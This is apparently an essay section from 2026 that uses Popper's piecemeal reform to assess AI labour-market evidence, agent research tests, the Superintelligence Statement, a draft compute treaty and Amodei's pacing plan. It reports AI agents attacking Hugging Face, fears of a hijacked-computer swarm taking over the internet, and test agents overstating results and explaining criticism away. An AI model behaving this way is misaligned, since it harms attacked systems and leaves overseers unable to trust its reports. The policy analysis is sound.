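Both sides expected AI systems to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought they might still fail at errands such as booking a flight. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet and that its spread through the economy was generally good. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, and that current AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They agreed that it would be dangerous for AI to improve itself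 rapidly and in secret inside a company.

One shared forecast, that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks too cautious. The mathematical results of 2026 don't quite refute it, because Alpöge guided much of the work, but few people would make the same forecast today.

The agreement also limits what economic statistics can settle. If both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, then both predicted little change in the labour market in 2026, and seeing little change would not favour either side.

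### Use, jobs and output

More than a billion people now use AI, but that figure counts someone who uses it for a minute a week the same as someone who uses it for most of the working day. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet Narayanan and Kapoor note that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That share has surely risen since. Even so, the number of users shows only how quickly companies can deliver AI, which nobody disputes, and not how much people have reorganised their work around it.

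The best evidence on jobs comes from payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of economy-wide job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

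The 19 per cent is a relative figure. If exposed and less exposed occupations each employed 100 young people at the start, and the less exposed ones now employ 110, the exposed ones would employ about 89. The gap combines losses in one group with gains in the other, and it doesn't show how much AI contributed to either. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January, when the estimate stood at 16 per cent, that AI was not the most plausible explanation. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing could also have discouraged firms from hiring beginners. But the 2022 rate rise becomes a weaker explanation the longer the gap keeps widening, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has widened steadily.

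Evidence from other countries is mixed. A 2026 policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on youth hiring in the United States and Britain. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused a decline in youth hiring in Canada, since it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

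On balance, these studies suggest that the change is gradual but not harmless. They also show how even a harm that develops slowly can go uncorrected. A firm that leaves 50 junior posts unfilled doesn't have to explain itself to anyone, as it would if it dismissed 50 people. The graduates who would have taken those posts can't tell whether they lost them to AI, to interest rates or to a better candidate. If too few beginners are learning a profession now, the shortage of experienced people may not become obvious for ten years.

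Productivity figures point the same way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. The economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, but Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes part of the upward revision to investment in AI. Building a data centre counts towards output before anyone uses it. The figures resemble those from the early decades of electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they can't show how long the delay will last.

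A more direct test is to give AI whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete freelance projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best system completed 2.5 per cent of them in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026, as Clark (2026) reports in *Fables writes GPU kernels; AI automation; and analog computation*. The index measures what AI can do, not what clients have hired it to do. AI still failed at five projects in six, which explains why freelancers still have work, but after another rise of the same size, their main protection would be clients' slowness to adopt AI.

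### Can AI do AI research?

If AI could take over AI research, laboratories could improve it without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Evidence on whether AI can do this best separates the two sides. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, although they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence.

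The laboratories themselves have adopted AI quickly. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that most people he meets at the leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI, and that AI has automated a major part of AI research and development. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in the answer. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, according to Anthropic, people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of incremental work on Claude, and that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without help, hasn't happened yet.

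Most formal tests give an AI agent a number to improve, such as a training speed, and agents now do well at these. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers, chosen so that no agent could look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

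The agents did all the engineering without help, and both papers failed. On a six-point scale, one scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, but then rejected them because of results on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budgets. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats that explained the criticism away, which is the opposite of what Popper admired in scientists.

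Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, have a known position to defend, but they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested a task between the two kinds by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI also struggled to learn from its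 own experience in a test with a complex board game.

These tests favour Narayanan and Kapoor, at least for the models tested. The harder question is how much a remaining weakness would slow research down. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a job. Suppose AI does some share of research a hundred times faster and people do the rest at the old speed:

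- If AI does half, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of the original time, so research goes about twice as fast.
- If AI does 90 per cent, research goes about nine times as fast.
- If AI does 99 per cent, research goes about fifty times as fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the law to explain why a large speed-up in coding may change little overall. But the law also supports part of their opponents' case, because most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. Years of modest gains would therefore be poor evidence that later gains will be modest too. Judgement about which ideas to pursue may be one of those last tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues found that agents lacked it in mid-2026.

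Outsiders can repeat such tests only on models they can access, so they can't check whether an unreleased model has since acquired that judgement.

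## Would stopping or slowing AGI be any less utopian?

Some people respond to this uncertainty by asking governments to stop or slow the work before AI can improve itself. Their opponents reply that prevention is the more utopian project, because restraining every laboratory on Earth requires a plan for the whole world. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, rejects the choice between an infeasible pause and a sudden totalitarian world government. The commenter would start with national governments, which could monitor computing power, enforce existing laws on AI companies, and commit themselves to international rules. This closely resembles piecemeal reform, but other proposals go further.

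### A worldwide prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Several say they still want AI tools that help to cure diseases.

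The signatories want to avoid a disaster and have no ideal society in mind. They also do better than the laboratories on the test of control, since public consent is one of their two conditions. In an American poll the institute released with the Statement, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because someone can dislike the status quo without opposing the race. It also covered only one of the countries that a prohibition would bind.

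Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Drug regulators make a similar demand. But a drug company can test a new medicine on a few hundred volunteers, whereas scientists would have to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone had built it. They might never agree, and the Statement doesn't specify who would decide whether they had.

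It is too short to show what enforcement would involve, but a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would forbid training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could go on using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would help to find hidden chips. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence and stop development before AGI could automate AI research, and it might last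 for decades.

The treaty would be an enormous undertaking, but it targets one activity. A hospital could keep the AI it has, and no school, court or pension fund would have to change because of it. By the test of scope, the treaty is much narrower than the changes AGI would bring.

The treaty does worse on control. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs it, and a country that wanted more computing power might have no vote. Scher and colleagues admit the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is lower than on the present course. The research ban is the most troubling part. They want to keep it narrow but expect it may have to expand to other approaches to AI. The ban could also be hard to criticize, because a scientist who suspected it was unnecessary might have to do forbidden research to show that.

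### Slowing down by days or months

Earlier in 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was arguing that companies must slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he attributes the change to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He hasn't given up the goal of powerful AI, but he revised a firmly stated view in response to events, which counts in his favour on the test of attachment.

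Others in the industry had already asked for something similar. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the November sequel, Amodei outlines a law to support the plan, which would require risk assessments and testing. It would also let the government block a model even if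 the company planned to use it only internally.

The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly better model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

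It is substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but not for AI progress, since the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the AI Futures Project's estimate, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, is slightly too low. The project expects the waiting periods to matter more:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
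|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout, but they suggest a problem with Amodei's plan. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. The longer waiting period would add less than half a year. His proposed law could achieve more, because an agency could lengthen the wait and officials could block models, but it has not yet passed.

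The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, but after the 14-day commitment he changed the figure to 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The comparison is fair if AI's dangers arrive suddenly, like a cliff, but the two sides dispute whether they will. If the dangers arrive gradually, like a slope, a slower driver has more time to notice and turn round.

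Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei claims careful work can make the risks very small but doesn't argue for it. Lifland's group also doubts the claim. It thinks superintelligence will be safe only after many years of slower work, which requires a deal with China, and it would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to reach one.

Pacing is the most piecemeal of the proposals in its method. Each measure has a date and a size, outsiders can estimate its effect, and a regulator can extend it. But Popper wanted reforms that remove an evil, and a measure can be easy to correct only because it does little.

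### Resilience without restriction

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favor addressing catastrophic risks mainly by making society more resilient to harm, rather than by limiting who can have AI. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with likely problems such as inequality.

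Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that limit access to AI "non-proliferation". Examples include licences for developers, export controls and bans on publishing a model's weights. Such policies leave fewer companies and governments in control of powerful AI, which gives them more power over everyone else. They also create single points of failure. Suppose a country licenses only three companies, and every bank, hospital and power station uses one of their models. An attacker who finds a flaw in one model can then reach about a third of these institutions. With thirty models in use, the same flaw would do less damage, and independent researchers with their own copies might have found it first. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so governments would need ever stricter controls to contain it.

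This is a strong objection to letting a few approved companies build what others may not. It is a weaker objection to banning superintelligence for everyone, since no company would then have a monopoly on it, although the inspectors would gain a good deal of power. Restraint can also include measures that spread power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 while making laboratories more transparent and distributing power among more companies and countries.

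Resilience depends on people surviving the first mistake, so it can't replace prevention if one failure could kill everyone. Resilience also takes time to build. A hospital needs months to train staff to work without its computers, and slower AI progress would give it that time. Governments can therefore pursue both resilience and prevention, though every restriction they add has some of the drawbacks Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

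| Test | Prohibition | Pacing | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent a catastrophe that nobody has yet suffered | Reduce the same risk but keep AI's benefits | Limit harms from whatever source |
| Scope | One activity, in every country | Leading companies first, other countries later | Many institutions, each changing separately |
| Correction | Governments can lift it, but may never learn whether they needed it | Regulators can lengthen or shorten it | Works for harms that people survive |
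| Control | Needs public consent, but great powers would enforce it | Companies for now, governments if a law passes | Spread widely, with nobody responsible for the whole |
| Attachment | Two conditions for ending it, but no agreed judge of either | Flexible timetable, fixed goal | Weak, since there is no single plan to defend |

### How far might prevention reach?

The draft treaty relies on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom considered a world without such obstacles. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons, luckily, require materials that are hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have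 made one by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon. He concluded that a vulnerable world would need extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance, or both. To illustrate the policing, he imagined everyone wearing cameras and microphones round their necks. Computers would screen the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He didn't recommend building this system, and he discussed the danger that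 it would make tyranny permanent.

A system in which the state watches people at every moment would completely fail Popper's test of control, because those people would be unlikely to complain about it. If preventing AGI required anything similar, the charge that prevention is also utopian would be right.

But most prohibitions don't require anyone to redesign society. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, because they damage the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Manufacturers changed their coolants, and governments have tightened the schedule several times as scientists reported new measurements.

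Whether AI can remain a similar case depends on how much computing power it needs. Prevention is piecemeal while dangerous AI needs a data centre, but would become much less so if a desktop computer were ever enough. Suppose a dangerous model takes 16,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it would take about 16, which is all the draft treaty lets people own without monitoring. To keep working, the treaty would have to cover ever smaller collections of chips, and eventually ordinary offices and homes. The ban on research is meant to slow this, but each year of enforcement would still bring the treaty a little closer to requiring Bostrom's cameras.

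### Popper on preventing war

Popper didn't consider a project utopian just because it covered the whole world. In a 1940 lecture, which leontrolski reprints, he supported institutions to prevent "international crime", by which he meant armed aggression and blackmail by states. People often called this idea utopian, he said, but he thought it "not even a very difficult problem". He compared these institutions to the ones that already prevented crime within a state.

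Popper was far too optimistic about how hard it would be for an international institution to prevent aggression. The United Nations, founded in 1945, has not ended armed aggression. But a reform can be very difficult without being utopian in his sense, so long as it leaves most of society as it is. An international body that inspects data centres would be closer to the institution he proposed than to Plato's republic.

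There are early signs of interest in international cooperation on AI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations in September to rein in the race to superintelligence, but asked for practical solutions. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a very small institution, but governments can test and expand it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that efforts on the necessary scale have many precedents when the will exists.

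### An evil that nobody has suffered

Popper's main reason for starting with evils is that people know what they are and their victims can describe them, as with war in 1940. This doesn't apply so easily to AI catastrophe, because nobody has lived through a disaster in which people lose control of AI.

Experts disagree, so they can't settle the matter on the victims' behalf. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That is alarming for any technology, but most respondents put the chance below 10 per cent.

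Klotz (2026) argues from the history of life in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the value of general intelligence is uncertain and that anyone who wants to create more of it has a duty of caution. He notes that horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while our species is about 300,000 years old and already threatens itself. The argument is too general to be much help here. It would also have counted against agriculture, and it doesn't settle whether a government should sign a treaty or require a 60-day wait.

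A reformer shouldn't have to wait for the first victims. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, most of the skin cancers it would prevent were decades away. But scientists had measured the thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica, and chemists could explain how chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, so the governments were extrapolating from a trend that had already been observed.

AI has a partial equivalent. Hugging Face can testify that OpenAI's agents attacked it, and few people would deny that this was bad. A piecemeal reformer could start with that harm by requiring companies to contain agents during tests, report escapes and admit inspectors. Amodei's argument for pacing also starts with the attack, though he then has to estimate what a stronger swarm would do. To support halting AI development for decades, someone must also believe that superintelligence built by present methods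 would probably be catastrophic, and there is much less agreement about that.

By Popper's standard, AI catastrophe is an evil worth guarding against, but it doesn't automatically take priority over the evils people already suffer. Someone with a currently incurable disease, for example, has a moral claim on whoever decides how long to delay a technology that might cure it.

### When problems have to be solved together

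J. McKenzie Alexander, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks Popper offered a false choice between fixing one problem at a time and reconstructing everything. In *We can work it out*, a book chapter from LSE Press, Alexander (2024) argues that some problems are so entangled that solving one makes others better or worse. A sensible reformer then considers them together, an approach Alexander calls "multifaceted social engineering".

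He explains the advantage with an idea from evolutionary biology. Each possible combination of policies is a point on a map, with better societies on higher ground. A piecemeal reformer walks uphill from where society is now and stops at the top of the nearest hill. There may be a much higher mountain across the valley, but the first steps towards it lead down. Changing several policies at once can take society across. Alexander's examples are Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Neither planned every detail of a new society, and both had wide support.

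Measures to restrain AI could work in combination even if each would do little alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Inspecting chips without limiting training would only show how many chips there are. A government that tried each measure by itself would find it costly and nearly useless, and might drop it.

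Alexander's argument therefore improves the test of scope. The number of institutions a reform changes matters less than whether it changes only those that depend on one another. Popper could accept this, since he allowed a piecemeal engineer to tackle a constitution. The test of correction is harder to satisfy, because Alexander expects that things may get worse before they get better. While things are getting worse, reformers can't easily tell whether the reform will eventually work or has failed. Utopian planners have always promised that the improvement would come later, and laboratory leaders could defend mass unemployment with the same promise.

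Attlee's reforms were safer than a leap of this kind because voters could keep some and reject others. After his party lost office in 1951, the Conservatives returned the steel industry to private owners but kept the National Health Service. An AI treaty would be safer if governments could likewise drop its research ban and keep its inspections. They should also agree beforehand on how much loss, over how many years, would lead them to reverse the policy.

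Alexander, like Cornelissen, notes that planners might one day gain the experience Popper said they lacked, but he adds that the Soviet Union tried central planning for decades and failed. Its planners judged factories by how much material they used, so factories made ever heavier chandeliers, which Khrushchev complained about in 1957. A limit on arithmetic operations could similarly encourage companies to get more capability out of each operation. This is partly why the draft treaty also restricts research, which illustrates how one control can create the need for another.

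### Popper's theory of knowledge against the warnings

Some of Popper's admirers reject the case for restraint altogether. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's theory of knowledge in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and followers such as the podcaster Brett Hall have used his ideas against the *AI 2027* scenario. Their argument is roughly this:

1. People are "universal explainers", who can create explanations that no existing data contain.
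2. Language models only recombine what people have written, so making them larger won't turn them into universal explainers. That would take a philosophical breakthrough.
3. Nobody can predict new knowledge, so forecasts of superintelligence are prophecy.
4. A true AGI would be a person, and confining it would be both wrong and likely to provoke conflict.
5. Moral knowledge grows together with other knowledge, so a mind that understood far more than we do would behave better than we do.

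The second premise has become harder to believe since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Deutsch's followers could answer that proving a conjecture is different from inventing a new explanation. But even if they are right, an AI doesn't need to invent explanations to be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, whether or not they were universal explainers. The third premise also counts against complacency, because if we can't predict what AI will discover, we can't predict that its discoveries will be safe.

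The argument relies most heavily on its last premise, and the best answer to that premise is Popper's own view that facts never settle decisions. A mind could therefore know every fact about human suffering and still decide to pursue something else. Deutsch's followers reply that moral ideas improve through criticism, as ideas about equality have. That is plausible, but the improvement was slow, and millions of people lived and died in slavery in the meantime. A powerful AI might likewise do a great deal of harm before it learned better.

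Their fourth premise would matter greatly if AGI turned out to be a person, since a treaty written to control tools would then govern someone with rights. A slower pace would give people more time to find out whether AGI is a person, so the premise isn't a reason to hurry.

Deutsch's followers are more persuasive about the harm of delay. They argue that problems persist because people don't yet know how to solve them, so anything that slows the growth of knowledge also harms people. Amodei makes the same point from experience in his September essay, writing that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up beneficial uses of AI. If it lasted for decades, it could lead to many such deaths, though nobody could identify which ones it had caused.
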